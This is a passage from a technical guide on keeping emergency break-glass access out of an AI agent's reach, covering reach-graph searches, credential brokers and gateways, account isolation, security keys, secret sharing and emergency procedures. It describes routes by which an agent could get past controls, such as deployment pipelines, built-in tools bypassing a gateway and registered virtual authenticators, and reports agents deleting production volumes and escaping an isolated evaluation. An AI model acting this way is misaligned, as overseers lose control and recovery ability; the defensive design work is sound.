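Let *R* be the marked set and *P* the set of things to protect. *P* contains every part of the emergency path, every way to reset its credentials, the alarms that report its use, and the backups that people would restore with it. The design passes if *R* and *P* have no node in common. If they share a node, the notes from step 3 show the route to it and therefore what to cut. The search handles each node and edge once, so a computer can search even a graph with 100,000 edges very quickly.

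Listing the edges is much harder than running the search. Reset routes are easy to miss. If the owner of a cloud account can reset its password by email, an agent that manages the company's internet domain may be able to redirect that email and so reach the account without any cloud permissions. An agent that handles help-desk requests may be able to replace an administrator's second sign-in factor. People can be part of a route too. If an administrator runs the agent's scripts without reading them, the agent can reach whatever that administrator can.

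New features also add edges. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced a fix for the PocketOS problem, but it also introduced keys that let automated build systems sign in to services as the whole workspace instead of as one user. These keys are convenient for a team, but an agent that controls the build system can use them too. The designer should also draw an edge wherever isolation depends on an untested assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a supposedly isolated security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

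### A route through the deployment pipeline

The 200-person company from the earlier example now has two emergency users in a separate AWS account, the emergency account. It copies its logs to another account, the log account, which also contains the alarms and the backup vault. The agent has no role in either. A third account, the management account, sets the rules for all the others.

The company describes the settings of its AWS accounts in text files in a repository. When someone changes a file, a deployment pipeline applies the change, using a deployment role that exists in every account except the management account. The engineers let the agent change the files because it often has to add servers. They draw eleven nodes:

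| Node | Nodes it leads to | Step at which the search finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | Production accounts, repository | Start |
| Production accounts | None | 1 |
| Repository | Deployment pipeline | 1 |
| Deployment pipeline | Deployment role | 2 |
| Deployment role | Production accounts, emergency account, log account | 3 |
| Emergency account | Emergency users | 4 |
| Log account and its alarms | Backup vault | 4 |
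| Emergency users | Production accounts, management account | 5 |
| Backup vault | None | 5 |
| Management account | All other accounts | 6 |
| Hardware keys in the safe | Emergency users | Never |

The engineers had checked the agent's own permissions, which lead only to the production accounts and the repository, but the search reaches everything except the hardware keys. The agent could change a file so that the pipeline deletes the emergency users or gives them a new sign-in method. A new sign-in method would be worse, because the emergency users have power over the management account, which this route would not reach without them.

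The engineers first consider revoking the agent's write access to the repository. This removes one edge from the graph, so the agent can reach nothing beyond the production accounts. Then one of them remembers that the pipeline runs on servers in a production account, where the agent is an administrator. The table is missing an edge from the production accounts to the pipeline. With that edge added, the agent can reach the emergency users even without write access to the repository. Requiring a person to review every file change would fail for the same reason.

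The company instead removes the deployment role from the emergency account and the log account. The new search finds only the agent's role, the production accounts, the repository, the pipeline and the deployment role, none of which is in the protected set. Removing the role only from the emergency account would have left the alarms and backups exposed. The company now has to maintain the two accounts by hand from its clean workstation, but they rarely change.

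This search is deliberately strict and treats the right to delete an object as the right to control it, although an agent that can delete an emergency user cannot necessarily sign in as that user. Ignoring delete rights would be risky, because an agent that deletes a rule blocking it gains access to whatever the rule protected. It is safer to run the strict search first and then examine each route it finds.

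Some sign-ins need two things, such as a password and a hardware key. A plain search would mark the account as reachable as soon as it found the password. To prevent this, the designer can give the account a counter that starts at two and drops by one as each item is found, and mark the account only when the counter reaches zero. A reset route that replaces both items at once needs its own edge that bypasses the counter.

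### What access-control theory proves

The graph shows permissions at one moment, but an agent may be able to change them. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman modeled this problem as a table of who has which rights over what, with a set of commands that change the table. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every possible set of commands, whether some sequence of them could give a particular right to someone who should not have it. Their proof uses changes to the table to imitate the steps of an arbitrary computer program, so an algorithm that could always determine this could also predict whether any program would stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

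The problem becomes easier if the commands are limited. In the take-grant model, someone with a "take" right over a node can acquire that node's rights, and someone with a "grant" right over a node can pass their own rights to it. In the same year, Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed that an algorithm can solve the problem for this model in time proportional to the size of the graph.

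The reach graph avoids the general problem by assuming the worst case, in which the agent fully controls anything it can alter. When the search ends, no edge leads out of *R*, so nothing the agent controls carries a right over anything outside *R*. If the graph is complete, the agent therefore cannot create a route to the emergency path on its own. Someone outside *R* still can, such as an administrator who gives the agent a new role, so the company has to run the search again whenever permissions change, preferably before the change takes effect.

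A cloud rule may allow an action only on servers with a certain label. If the agent can edit those labels, the condition does not restrict it, and the designer should draw the edge as if there were no condition.

### Taking credentials away from the agent

PocketOS could have cut the route at its first step by keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked. A credential broker does this by storing secrets on a separate machine. The agent refers to each secret by name, and the broker inserts the real one only after approving the call.

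*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a broker of this kind combined with a gateway that checks each request. A user signs every message with a personal key, and the gateway rejects repeated messages and, by default, any whose timestamp is more than 300 seconds off. Each of the agent's tool calls must refer to the latest verified message. The gateway then checks whether that user may use the tool, whether details such as the file or recipient are allowed, and whether the agent has made too many calls. The rules are stored on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

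A gateway doesn't protect anything if the agent can go around it. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in tools for commands, files and the web switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never called the gateway. He proposes three remedies. The weakest is a program that checks the configuration for overlapping tools. A stronger one blocks the agent's access to the host machine's files and puts it on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway. He considers the broker the strongest, because an agent that gets around the gateway still has no secret to use.

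Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios, ran each five times, and counted a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached its tool, whichever model made it, and each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The consistency across models is more useful than the blocking itself, which Kodathala acknowledges was expected because the rules barred the caller in these tests from using those tools.

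The rules also blocked legitimate work. In a separate banking test, the gateway stopped all seven payments and account changes that served the attacker, but also a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks the models completed fell from 100% to 80%.

The gateway would not necessarily have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Kodathala excludes cases where an authorized owner takes a destructive action that the rules permit, and the PocketOS agent was working for people who were allowed to delete volumes. The broker would have removed the token from the file, but the rules would also have had to forbid deletion. Abdelwahab makes the stronger claim that an agent cannot go rogue when it uses Railway's own connection for agents, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. That can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach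 the API.

In the reach graph, the designer draws an edge from the agent to everything its permitted calls can change. The broker must stay out of the agent's reach, because whoever controls the broker can use every secret in it. If the company installs the broker through a pipeline the agent can alter, the broker adds a route from the agent to the emergency path.

The break-glass credential should never go into the broker, even under a rule that reserves it for people. A mistake in the rules would give the agent access to it, and nobody could retrieve it if the broker failed. The clean workstation also needs its own network connection so that people can still work when the agent's only network exit is closed.

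Ganesan points out that secrets kept in a vault or behind a proxy are still bearer tokens. He proposes instead using keys that never leave a hardware chip, but he has not fully built this alternative.

### Letting only a broker make changes

A broker can also limit what happens after a call has been approved. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system in which the agent can only propose a change to production. A separate admission service examines the proposal and signs a certificate for that one change. The broker checks the certificate, obtains a temporary credential limited to that change, carries it out, and records the result.

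Before acting, the broker checks that the signature is genuine, that the request matches the certificate, and that the certificate has not expired or been used before. It also compares the system's current state with the state the admission service saw, in case it has changed. Each certificate includes the value of a central counter at the time of signing, so people can cancel all outstanding certificates at once by raising the counter.

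He and Yu give a proof sketch that an untrusted agent cannot change production without a valid certificate for exactly that change. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent has no permanent credentials that can change production.
- Production accepts changes only from the broker and the temporary identities it creates.
- The broker, its records, the signing keys, the cancellation service and the cloud provider's access controls all work correctly.
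- Every limit in a certificate is one that the cloud provider or the broker can enforce.
- Break-glass identities are outside the agent's path and share no credentials with it.

The theorem does not prove its last assumption, so the designer of an emergency path has to establish it separately. The designer can use the reach graph to check both this assumption and the one about the agent's credentials. The theorem also does not prove that an approved change is safe. If the admission service signs a certificate to delete the emergency users, the broker will delete them. The broker's own permissions should therefore exclude the emergency account, whatever the certificate allows.

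To make production accept changes only from the broker, He and Yu use an organisation-wide rule on AWS that denies high-risk changes to everyone else. Read literally, this rule also blocks emergency users when the broker is down. Their design includes an emergency override signed by a human operator, but the broker has to verify and execute it. The override therefore helps when, for example, the cancellation service is unreachable, but not when the broker itself has failed. Emergency users need an explicit exemption from the rule, and the agent must not be able to edit the rule or the exemption.

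He and Yu built a prototype of the broker and tested it on AWS and on Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines. It typically added 28 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 137 milliseconds to an AWS firewall change, which is negligible for rare, risky changes. They also ran 1,000 cases in each of nine fault and attack scenarios, and the broker rejected every invalid request. In these scenarios, they simulated the network failures and tested faults they had designed the broker to catch. The results show that the checks work as intended but provide little evidence about routes that nobody included in the tests.

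After someone raised the counter, the broker took at most 5.2 seconds to reject all the old certificates. This gives people a quick way to stop an agent's pending changes. But a temporary AWS credential lasts at least 15 minutes, and the broker checks the counter only before it creates the credential, so a change already under way could continue while people try to repair the damage.

### Moving the emergency path out of the agent's territory

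Besides using brokers to restrict what the agent can do, the designer can place the emergency path where the agent has no role at all. On AWS this means a separate account for the emergency users and another for logs and backups. Neither should have a deployment role, shared administrator or automatic configuration from accounts the agent manages. The owner's email address for these accounts should be on a domain the agent does not manage, and the agent should not be able to cancel their payments or close them.

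A separate tenant (a customer's self-contained copy of a service) gives similar protection for backups and logs, but an Entra ID emergency account has to be in the tenant it is meant to rescue. Entra ID can protect these accounts with restricted management administrative units. Once an administrator puts the accounts into such a unit, only people with a role assigned for that unit can change them. An agent with an ordinary user-administrator role for the whole company could then no longer disable the accounts or reset their sign-in methods.

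A Global Administrator, or anyone else who manages role assignments, can still assign themselves a role for the unit, so the unit is a weak defence against an agent with either kind of access. The unit also does not protect the policies that exempt the emergency accounts from sign-in restrictions, because those policies are not members of it. The company has to deny the agent permission to edit these policies and route any changes it proposes through a person.

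### Making deletion slow or impossible

If a route remains, a delay can give people time to undo the damage. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway waited 48 hours to erase a volume deleted on its dashboard, but immediately erased one deleted through the API. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to API deletions and also delays the deletion of the volume's backups.

The delay has to be longer than people might take to notice the deletion. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty. But if an agent quietly deleted an unused emergency account on a Friday afternoon, the deletion would become final on Sunday afternoon, and a company with nobody monitoring its systems at weekends wouldn't find out until Monday. A delay also gives no protection if the agent can shorten it or permanently erase items that are waiting for deletion.

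Someone must also be able to undo the deletion. Entra ID keeps a deleted user for 30 days, but an administrator has to restore the account. If the agent has deleted the emergency accounts and locked out all the other administrators, nobody in the company can restore them. A second emergency account solves this problem if the agent cannot reach it, but probably not if both accounts are in the same group and have the same administrators.

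Write-once storage protects backups better than a delay does. The storage service blocks everyone, including administrators, from overwriting or deleting a copy until a date the company has set. The company cannot shorten this period, even if it has saved something by mistake, such as personal data that the law requires it to delete. An agent that can add copies may also run up a large bill that nobody can reduce until the date passes.

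Write-once storage protects backups from deletion, but if they are encrypted and the agent can delete the key, no one can read them. The key therefore needs to be protected along with the backups. AWS waits at least seven days before deleting an encryption key, which helps if an alarm outside the agent's reach reports the request.

If an agent corrupts data instead of deleting it, the company's normal backups will copy the corrupted data too, so the company has to keep older copies for longer than it might take to discover the corruption. Crane's three-month-old backup was too old to run a rental business from, but if an agent had slowly corrupted the data instead, that backup might have been the only clean copy.

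### Ordinary automation that breaks the path

A simple maintenance program can destroy an emergency path as thoroughly as an agent can. The designer should therefore check what every automated identity can reach, including those of programs that have worked without trouble for years.

Cleanup programs are the most obvious danger. Suppose a program disables every account that nobody has used for 90 days, and the holders test the emergency account on the first day of each quarter. The tests on 1 July and 1 October are 92 days apart, so the program disables the account two days before the October test, and the holders couldn't use it if an outage happened in those two days.

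Testing more often would help, but the exemption Microsoft recommends is safer. The exemption should identify the account by its permanent identifier, since someone may rename the account. The list of exemptions belongs in the protected set, because an agent that can edit the list can get the cleanup program to disable the account. People should also receive an alarm whenever anything disables, deletes or changes an emergency account.

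A program that automatically replaces passwords and keys can lock people out of the emergency account and let the agent in. If it changes the emergency password, the copy in the safe no longer works. The program will probably save the new password in a vault, and the agent can use it if it can read that vault. GitHub advises organisations to rotate secrets other than user credentials regularly and to automate their management wherever possible, which is good advice for the tokens that programs use. Holders should replace emergency credentials by hand, however, and test the new ones before they destroy the old.

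Security scanners may also cut off people's emergency access. In GitGuardian's data, long-lived secrets account for 60% of violations of companies' own secrets policies. A break-glass credential is long-lived by design, so a program that automatically revokes such secrets must exempt it.

Policy-repair programs compare a system's settings with an approved template and undo any differences. They are useful against accidental changes and intruders, but they can't distinguish an intruder's change from an emergency repair. If the template does not include the emergency accounts' exemption from sign-in policies, the program removes it. During an incident, the program may restore a faulty setting a few minutes after someone corrects it by hand.

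He and Yu's broker handles part of this problem well. In its strictest mode, it rejects any certificate if the relevant settings have changed since approval, so a manual repair invalidates the agent's pending changes to the same settings. But the agent can still submit a new proposal based on the repaired state. To prevent that, people have to stop the agent or close the admission service.

People also need a switch that pauses the repair program and the deployment pipeline. Railway has added one that lets customers stop automatic deployments without disconnecting the code repository. An agent that can operate the switch can turn deployments back on, so the company should keep the switch in an account that the agent cannot reach. People must add the emergency fix to the template before they turn the automation back on, or the repair program will undo it.

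## Choosing the credential and the people who hold it

The search of the company's reach graph found every node except the pair of hardware keys in the safe. A password on paper in the same safe would have been as well hidden only until somebody typed it. The designer can compare credentials by asking whether software that has read everything on a computer, including its files, its memory and whatever people type, could use each credential without a person's help.

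| Credential | What the software can learn | Can it use the credential alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Password | The whole password, from a file or as someone types it | Yes, until someone changes it |
| One-time-code seed (the stored number from which an app calculates six-digit codes) | The seed, if it is on the computer; otherwise only the codes people type | Yes with the seed; with a typed code, for a minute or so at most |
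| Recovery codes | The codes, if someone saved them | Yes, once per code |
| Service-account secret | The whole secret | Yes, because it is meant for software |
| Certificate on a smartcard | The PIN, but not the private key | Often, while the card is in the reader |
| Synced passkey | Sometimes the private key, depending on the device and the sync service | Possibly |
| Device-bound security key | The PIN, but not the private key | No, because someone has to touch it |

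One-time codes are often less safe than they seem. The code changes every 30 seconds or so, but the seed that generates it stays the same, and a team that shares an emergency account may save a picture of the setup code so that every holder can load it. Anyone who finds the picture can calculate all future codes. Recovery codes create a similar risk, because many services issue them when someone sets up a stronger sign-in method, and that person may leave them in a downloads folder. Even an account with a security key is then only as safe as that folder. The company's emergency users in AWS should also have no access keys, because programs can use those secrets without a person touching a security key.

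A smartcard keeps its private key on a chip, so nobody can copy the key from the computer. But many cards have no button that a person must press to approve a signature, so a program that knows the PIN can keep requesting signatures while the card is inserted. A smartcard's certificate also expires, and Microsoft requires that emergency credentials not expire. NVISO's *Emergency Accounts*, advice from a security consultancy, adds that certificates need a working chain of trust, which could also fail in an emergency. It also rejects phones and Windows laptops as authenticators, because someone would have to keep them charged and updated inside the safe.

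A passkey is a private key that signs its owner in without a password. A synced passkey is copied to several devices and usually to a cloud service, so its safety depends on the sync account, including how the help desk can reset that account. A device-bound passkey stays on one device, which makes it easier to protect but also easier to lose, so an organisation needs several. Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts use a different sign-in method from administrators' everyday accounts, so that a fault in one method does not disable both.

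### Signing in with a security key

The standard behind security keys and passkeys is W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), from the body that sets standards for the web. A sign-in has six steps:

1. The server generates a challenge, a random number for this sign-in only, and sends it to the browser.
2. The browser adds the origin, which is the address of the site it is connected to. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the challenge and the origin, and sends this to the key with the site's domain name.
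3. The key looks for a credential that belongs to that domain. For a look-alike site there is none, so the sign-in stops.
4. The holder touches the key. If the server requires it, the holder also enters a PIN or gives a fingerprint, which the key checks itself.
5. The key raises a counter and signs the browser's hash together with a fingerprint of the domain, the counter and a set of yes-or-no flags. The private key never leaves the device.
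6. The server checks the challenge, origin, domain and flags, and verifies the signature with the public key it stored at registration. If the counter has not risen, someone may have copied the credential, although a fault can have the same effect.

Someone who records a sign-in cannot replay it, because the next one has a new challenge. Four of the flags matter for an emergency credential:

| Flag | Meaning when set | Value to want |
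|---|---|---|
| User presence | Someone touched the key or passed a similar test | Set |
| User verification | The key also checked a PIN, fingerprint or the like | Set |
| Backup eligibility | The private key may be copied to other devices | Not set |
| Backup state | A copy exists now | Not set |

A server that follows the standard always requires user presence, but it requires user verification only if its operator has chosen that setting. Backup eligibility is fixed when the key creates the credential, so checking it once, at registration, is enough.

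The authenticator sets these flags itself, and an authenticator can be a program. W3C describes virtual authenticators, which imitate security keys so that developers can test websites automatically. A setting that is on by default makes them pass every presence test. Such a program cannot impersonate a registered hardware key, because it lacks the private key. But an agent that is allowed to add a sign-in method to the emergency account could register a program that reports a touch every time. The server can guard against this by requiring attestation, in which the device signs its registration with a key from the manufacturer to show what model it is. The designer should still treat the right to register a credential as equal to holding one.

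### What a touch does not prove

A valid signature with the presence flag set shows that someone touched the key during the sign-in, but not that the person knew what the touch approved. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but a simple security key has no screen, so the holder reads the prompt on the computer. If hostile software controls the computer, the prompt can be false. The origin check also fails, because the key receives only a hash from the computer and cannot verify which address went into it.

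Suppose a holder opens the Entra ID sign-in page on an infected laptop, just after a program on the laptop has started its own sign-in to the same account. The holder sees a request for a touch, touches the key, and lets the program in. The page then shows an error, and the holder tries again and succeeds. Most people would not suspect anything. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so the key alone cannot prevent this attack. Holders also need the clean workstation or a separate display that shows what they are approving.

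The key's protection also ends once the holder has signed in. The website then usually gives the browser a cookie, which is a bearer token, so software that can read the cookie can use it without the key.

Leaving a key plugged in exposes it to related risks that it doesn't face in a safe. Software on the computer can record the PIN the next time someone types it, and after that it needs only someone's touch on the key to use the credential. That touch may come within the hour if the holder also uses the key for everyday work, and some people brush against a small key by accident. Software can also enter wrong PINs until the key locks, at least temporarily, which would keep people from using the credential.

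### A service account as a second route

Everything so far depends on a person being able to sign in. A faulty policy can block every human account, including the emergency ones if nobody exempted them. A service account, called a service principal in Entra ID, is an identity for a program. Most such policies don't affect it because they apply only to people. In *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, Merill Fernando asks whether organisations should keep one with the Global Administrator role as a backup. Fernando works for Microsoft but writes in a personal capacity.

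He put the question to his followers on LinkedIn and X. Of 817 votes, 165 were yes, 327 no and 325 maybe, which shows only that practitioners disagree. The comments are more useful, because two people reported using an application's permissions to get back into organisations whose administrators were all locked out. Recovery through Microsoft's support staff is slow by design, because they must be sure they are not handing the organisation to a thief. Recovery can be impossible when a free account has no payment card or contract to prove who owns it.

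There are serious objections to using a service account, though. It cannot perform multi-factor authentication as a person does. Anyone with the Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator role can add a new credential to it and so become Global Administrator without needing the original secret. Commenters also pointed out that restricted units, which protect emergency users from ordinary administrators, don't cover service accounts.

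Fernando proposes keeping the account's private key in a hardware device that never releases it, and sending an alarm at every use. This deals with theft of the original key. A device can also require a touch before it signs, but Entra ID does not detect the touch and would accept a second certificate stored in an ordinary file. The reach graph has an edge to the service account from everyone who manages applications, and an agent that deploys software often has the right to manage them.

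He leans towards yes for free and development accounts and is undecided about large customers with their own contacts at Microsoft. For an organisation with an agent, the answer depends on who can add credentials. If the agent or its everyday operators can, they can get in through the service account, and the organisation would do better to exempt its human emergency accounts properly and test them. Companies that manage hundreds of customers' systems have a stronger reason to want a service account, since they would otherwise have to look after hundreds of physical keys. But if they use the same application and key everywhere, anyone who steals that key can get into every customer's systems.

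### Accounts, safes and seals

Microsoft advises keeping emergency credentials in fireproof safes in separate locations. NVISO argues that one account is now enough if it has several keys in different places. Several keys help if a safe burns or a key breaks, but not if someone deletes the account or removes its role. With two accounts and one key for each, an organisation has no emergency access left if it loses one safe and the account that the other safe's key opens. It can avoid this by registering both keys to both accounts, which the standard allows, so that either key opens either account. A thief with one key gains little from the second account, since both have the same powers.

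NVISO also suggests buying the keys from two manufacturers, in case researchers find a flaw in one model. Its advice to permit emergency sign-ins only from known locations is riskier. The company in the running example bought SIM cards from a second carrier for emergencies, and a sign-in over that network would come from an address outside the known locations.

An emergency account can be shared or personal. Microsoft describes both and prefers shared accounts as the standard. With a shared account, the sign-in log shows that someone used the key and PIN but not who, so the custodians need a written record of who opened the safe. Personal accounts put a name in the log and let administrators work from home. But they add more powerful accounts, each of which needs attention when its owner leaves, and a key taken home tends to end up plugged into a laptop. If an agent runs on those laptops,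 a shared account with its key in a safe is the better choice.

NVISO recommends giving the safe's combination to one person and the key's PIN to another, or splitting the combination between two people, so that no one can use the credential alone. A fingerprint can replace the PIN, but then the person whose fingerprint it is has to be present.

Many organisations put the key in a tamper-evident bag with a serial number. The bag should show at the next inspection whether someone has opened it, though it can't prevent that, and the check works only if the inspector compares the number with a record kept elsewhere. In the 1990s Roger Johnston and Anthony Garcia of Los Alamos National Laboratory studied 94 kinds of security seal, some of them in use for critical purposes, and learned to defeat all of them with quick, cheap and simple methods. The seals varied in design, so the result doesn't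 give a failure rate for plastic bags, but an intact seal is at best weak evidence that nobody has opened the bag. Photographing the sealed bag and having a second person inspect it make a crude substitution harder.

For a security key, the server's log is better evidence than the seal, because nobody can use the key without contacting the server. For a password on paper, the seal may be the only evidence, but a person can read the password, put it in a new bag and use it months later. This is another reason to prefer the key.

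When a holder leaves, the organisation has to change the combination of every safe that person could open. Microsoft also wants a review of the authorized holders after any change in IT staff and at least every 90 days, while NVISO considers twice a year the minimum. If the departing person knew a PIN, someone must take out each key and change the PIN on it. The organisation should then count the keys and compare them with the credentials registered to each account, because that person may have registered an extra one. Nobody can count the copies of a password, so the holders have to replace it.

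### Why the company's password vault is the wrong place

A digital vault has advantages over a safe because it records every reading, can require approval, and is available to a holder who is far from the office. Many companies already keep their other administrator passwords in one. But the vault is usually run by the same people and automation that administer everything else, so it has the same weaknesses as an approval system or a credential broker within the agent's reach. If people sign in to the vault through the identity provider, they also lose access to it when the identity provider fails.

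The breach of Uber in September 2022 is probably the best-known example. An intruder who had a contractor's password kept sending sign-in requests to the contractor's phone until the contractor approved one. The intruder claimed to have then found a script on a shared network drive that contained an administrator's password for the vault where Uber kept its privileged credentials, and to have obtained credentials from the vault for many other systems, including Uber's cloud accounts. In its statement, Uber confirmed the repeated requests and said that the intruder had gained elevated permissions on several tools, but it did not mention the vault. The evidence for that part is mainly the intruder's word and screenshots.

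The intruder was a person, but an agent could have done everything after the first step by reading files, much as the PocketOS agent found its token. The vault may well have stored its contents securely, but anyone with the administrator's password could retrieve them, and someone had written that password into a script so that a program could use it. The intruder would also have obtained any break-glass credential stored there.

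A vault can reasonably hold things that are useless on their own, such as an extra copy of a security key's PIN. It should not hold the only copy, because the key would then be unusable if the vault failed.

### Splitting a secret

When a system accepts only a password or an encryption key, an organisation can divide that secret among several people. According to NVISO, organisations commonly used to do this by giving an emergency account a long password and handing out pieces of it. If one piece is lost, so is the password, and each piece makes the rest easier to guess. If three people each hold four characters of a 12-character password, any two of them have only about 78 million possibilities left to try (94⁴, for the characters on an ordinary keyboard). A sign-in page would block that many attempts, but an encrypted file has no way to limit them.

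Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a line but one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The person who sets it up chooses a random slope, here 3, and works modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The line is

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

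- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which leaves the remainder 2.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 16, which leaves the remainder 5.

The secret is the value at 0. Holders 1 and 2 can recover it together by subtracting holder 1's share from holder 2's to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. Subtracting the slope from holder 1's share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. A secret of 0 with a slope of 10 would produce the share 10, and so would a secret of 1 with a slope of 9. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes were equally likely. Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 11. To require three holders, the person chooses a curve with an x² term, which takes three points to determine. Each additional required holder adds a term with the next power of x.

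The method does not detect a wrong share. If holder 3 submits 6 instead of 5, holders 1 and 3 calculate a secret of 1 and cannot tell from the numbers that it is wrong. If the secret were an emergency password, they would find out only when the sign-in failed.

The larger weakness is that the holders must reassemble the secret to use it. Two holders type their shares into one computer, which rebuilds the password, and any program that can read that computer's memory can then copy the password and use it without them. The computer that first divided the secret also held all of it. Shamir's method therefore protects a secret in storage, but to protect it in use the holders need a clean workstation and must replace the secret afterwards. A hardware key in a safe that takes two people to open avoids this, because nobody has to reassemble the private key.

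### How many holders

The quorum, k, is the number of the n holders who must act together. If each holder is available with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k are available is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For two out of three, with p = 0.9, this is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

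The same sum gives the chance that a thief gets enough shares. Suppose each holder has a 0.05 chance of being compromised within a year, through theft, deception or bad intent. Both numbers are assumptions made for comparison. The last two columns add shared causes, with a 2% chance that one event makes all the holders unavailable and a 1% chance that one event exposes all their shares.

| Arrangement | Enough holders available | Enough compromised | Available, with shared cause | Compromised, with shared cause |
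|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 99.0% | 9.75% | 97.0% | 10.7% |
| 2 of 2 | 81.0% | 0.25% | 79.4% | 1.25% |
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.73% | 95.3% | 1.72% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% | 97.2% | 1.11% |
| 1 of 2 for the safe and 1 of 2 for the PIN | 98.0% | 0.95% | 96.0% | 1.94% |

Splitting a credential between two people with no substitutes is secure but fails in almost one emergency out of five. If no shared cause affects several holders at once, requiring three of five holders is more reliable in an emergency than requiring two of three, and it cuts the risk of compromise to about a sixth. With shared causes, the security advantage is much smaller, with a risk of 1.11% for three of five and 1.72% for two of three. Adding holders cannot reduce the risk of compromise below that of the shared cause, which is 1% here.

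If all five holders keep their shares on laptops controlled by one management tool, an agent that operates the tool could read all five shares. An organisation therefore gains more from storing the shares on paper in different places, and from choosing holders in different departments and cities, than from increasing the number of holders from three to five.

The scheme in the last row of the table needs no cryptography. Two people know the combination of the safe, two others know the PIN, and one person from each pair is enough to gain access. This works nearly as well as a two-of-three scheme. The table's numbers understate its protection against software, because a program that has learned both the combination and the PIN still cannot open the safe.

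The risk of compromise grows over time for every quorum. If nobody notices the thefts and the shares stay the same for five years, each holder's chance of compromise rises to about 23%, and the chance that two of three are compromised rises to 13%. If the organisation issues new shares every year and destroys the old ones, the five-year total is about 3.6%, because a thief needs two shares from the same year. These figures also don't account for response time, and reaching three people at night takes longer than reaching one.

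### The ceremonies for the internet's root key

The best-documented example of several people sharing control of a powerful key comes from the domain name system, which translates names into network addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that the answers are authentic. *Inside the Room*, published by ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, explains that the top key in this system, the root key-signing key, signs a second key, which signs the data in the root zone. ICANN uses the top key only at formal ceremonies.

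IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the key signing ceremonies, usually holds them four times a year, alternating between a site in California and one in Virginia (*Key Signing Ceremonies*). CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) lists the attendees as staff from ICANN and Verisign (which maintains the root zone), external auditors, and trusted community representatives, who are independent experts from around the world. A representative writing in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) describes two duties: to watch every step and check the tamper-evident bags, seals and serial numbers, and to hold a physical key to one of the inner boxes.

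The private key stays in hardware security modules, devices that sign data without releasing the key. Any three of the seven representatives assigned to a site can activate them. With the probabilities used above, enough representatives would be available 99.98% of the time, and there would be a 0.38% chance that three or more were compromised. That chance is higher than with three of five, but a thief would also have to get into a guarded building in front of cameras.

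IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the records of a ceremony held on the afternoon of 12 August 2026: the planned script, the annotated script from the day, footage from three cameras, the signing computer's logs, and a copy of its operating system with a fingerprint for checking it. The participants prepared signatures both for carrying out a planned change of the root key and for reversing it, so that they would not have to be reassembled in a hurry. They also destroyed two old hardware modules, and IANA published the certificate of destruction. Two modules at the Virginia site had been destroyed in April, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026). Representatives were replaced at earlier ceremonies, so a change of people leaves the same kind of record as a change of equipment.

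The ceremonies are a poor model for responding to an emergency. Each takes about four hours and produces the next quarter's signatures weeks before anyone needs them, and IANA keeps the following day free in case something goes wrong. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe had failed and a locksmith had to drill it open. The internet kept working because the existing signatures were still valid. A company whose agent is deleting data can't wait that long, so it has good reason to keep a second safe.

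An organisation can hold a similar ceremony when it creates or replaces a credential. NVISO recommends that the holders meet to watch the keys being registered, set the PINs themselves, and test each account before the keys go into the safes. They need a short written script, one witness who is not an administrator, a record of serial numbers, and about an hour.

The 200-person company does this with two safes, one in the office and one at its lawyer's. Each contains a security key for both Entra ID accounts and both AWS emergency users. The finance director knows the combination of the office safe, the office manager knows the other combination, and the engineers know the PINs. To get in, either the finance director or the office manager opens a safe, and any engineer supplies the PIN. In case all five engineers are gone, each safe also contains a sealed envelope with the PIN of the key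 in the other safe, so someone who opens only one safe has a key and the wrong PIN. The finance director and the office manager could together get in without an engineer at any time, and the company accepts that risk.

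## Using the credential in an emergency and closing it afterwards

Suppose an alarm at three in the morning reports that the 200-person company's agent is deleting servers in AWS, and the engineers find that their everyday accounts no longer work. The holders follow a printed procedure:

1. Declare the emergency by phone, or on another channel the agent does not run. An agent that reads the company's chat may take a message about the repair as an instruction. The call also tells everyone else to stop making changes.
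2. Bring in a second person, who reads out the steps, checks each command before the holder runs it and writes down the times. In this company the emergency takes two people anyway, since one opens the safe and another knows the PIN.
3. Fetch the key. Note the bag's number and condition before opening it, because nobody can check the seal afterwards.
4. Start the clean workstation on its own network connection, so that no other software can read the session.
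5. Sign in at the address on the printed sheet. The agent may be able to edit links on the company's internal website.
6. Stop the agent, so that it cannot undo the repair.
7. Repair the system, starting with one ordinary administrator account. People can then return to the primary path.
8. Sign out and end every session of the emergency account. An open session still works after the key is back in the safe.
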